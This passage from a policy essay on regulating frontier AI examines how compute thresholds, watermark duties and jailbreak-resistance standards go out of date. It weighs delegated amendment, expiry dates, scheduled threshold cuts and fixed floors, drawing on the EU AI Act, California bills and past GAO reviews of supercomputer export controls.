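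The disagreement is clearer on watermarks. Schuett and colleagues would allow fairly specific rules because there are standards to borrow, but they also report that people can often tamper with watermarks. A rule that named one watermarking method would belong in the sixth row, since it would become obsolete when someone published a way to remove the mark. A duty to label AI-generated material would last longer if an agency could replace the required method.

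Several of the practices combine a lasting duty with details that go out of date. Schuett and colleagues wanted evaluation rules to stay abstract because each developer knows best how to draw out its own models' abilities. That is a good reason not to prescribe the test, but it doesn't count against a fixed rule that the developer must hand over every result. Similarly, a law can require a developer to publish its safety policy without specifying which safeguards it must include.

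They also suggest that standards bodies could set a required level of resistance to jailbreaks and let developers choose how to reach it. Such a target would outlast any one technique, because developers could switch methods without waiting for a new rule. Like other pass marks, it would still become outdated as attackers invented new jailbreaks.

### Letting officials change the number

Schuett and colleagues advise leaving requirements that need frequent changes to whoever can amend them most easily, which is rarely the legislature. The EU has done this with its compute threshold. According to Maldonado, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law, and lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Officials therefore decide when to change the threshold and who the new one will cover. They may also leave it unchanged,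 and in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update.

American drafters have tried narrower and wider versions of this power. *Legal Considerations* explains that the final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency set a new compute figure from 2027, but kept the $100 million cost condition in the statute. If the agency did nothing, the original figure would stay in force. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to choose and update a "set of technical conditions". The narrower power leaves less room for favouritism, but it would not have fixed the supercomputer controls in 2000, when the metric had failed as well as the threshold.

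Agencies are faster than legislatures but can still be slow. In the United States, they must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two chips to stay within the limits. The department took a year to announce a rule covering the redesigned chips, though it then waived the 30-day wait. Companies can also challenge an agency's rule in court on grounds that don't apply to statutes.

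Congress tried to restrain the President's power over the supercomputer limit by requiring a report to justify each change. Each report had to cover the availability of similar computers abroad, all potential military uses of the computers, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report addressed 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000.

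The same problem recurred in 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they had chosen the threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops. They had relied partly on a self-reported list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Of the 29 computers the government had approved for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they had compared many sources, and Defense said that a full study of military uses was impractical because computers changed so quickly.

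That may be true, but the limit changed every time, even when the reasons were weak. A duty to give reasons restrains officials only if someone can block a change that lacks them. For AI, a legislature could bar a new threshold from taking effect until the agency has published its data and calculations, and let a court suspend the threshold if they are missing. Checking whether they were published would be a bright-line test, although judging their quality would not.

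### Reviews, expiry dates and schedules

SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as Maldonado notes, so California's legislature would still have to pass any change. This leaves officials little discretion beyond choosing what to recommend, but it delays changes. A review can also become a formality. Winter and Bullock report that this often happens in American agencies, although such reviews often work well in other countries.

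An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a rule, and one would have suited the supercomputer controls. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful measure, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. With an expiry date, supporters would have had to win a vote to keep the controls.

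But an expiry date lets opponents of a useful rule end it by delaying its renewal. If officials may renew the rule themselves, they control whether it continues. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by putting expiry dates only on thresholds and pass marks, while keeping the reporting duties permanent. A two-year expiry period would match the average life of a supercomputer limit.

A schedule written into the law could lower the compute threshold without any official having to act. Suppose a legislature wants to keep covering models as dangerous as those that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023. If it assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, it can halve the threshold every nine months, which cuts it by a factor of 16 over three years. If the compute needed actually halves every twelve months, the right cut is a factor of 8, and the scheduled threshold ends up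 half as high as it should be. That is still closer than a fixed threshold, which would be eight times too high. A start-up could also look up next year's threshold. Both the schedule and the fixed threshold would fail if compute stopped predicting capability.

An early version of SB 1047 defined its scope directly by capability, covering any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That wording would have kept up with better algorithms, but someone would have had to judge what was reasonable to expect. Winter and Bullock suggest stating a threshold's purpose in the law so that courts can interpret unclear wording in line with that purpose. This gives judges some of the discretion that officials would otherwise have, and there is little evidence of how well such clauses work.

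### Presumptions and a fixed floor

A rebuttable presumption like the EU's allows exceptions to a threshold one model at a time, because a developer can argue that its model should not be covered even though it exceeds the threshold. As the best models improve, older and weaker ones can leave the category without any change to the threshold itself.

Officials have to judge each developer's argument for exemption, and the work grows as the threshold ages and more models exceed it. If developers sought exemptions for a third of the 103 to 306 models projected to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, the AI Office would have 34 to 102 cases to decide. Designating dangerous models below the threshold would require still more judgement.

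Lawmakers can also place a fixed floor beneath a safety case, like the leverage ratio in banking. To make the floor last, they would draw it mainly from the first two rows of the ranking. The developer would address newer dangers in its safety case and revise it when the technology changed. Officials would have wide discretion over the safety case but could not waive the floor.

The drawback is that developers must satisfy both the minimum requirements and the safety case, and the regulator still needs experts to review the arguments. Reviewers may also become less critical of a weak safety case once they know the developer has met the minimum. Drafters could set the compute threshold for the minimum requirements well below the one for the safety case, so that it takes longer to become outdated. Setting it at 10^25 instead of 10^26 FLOP would add about 30 months, and the extra developers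 it covered would face only the lighter duties.
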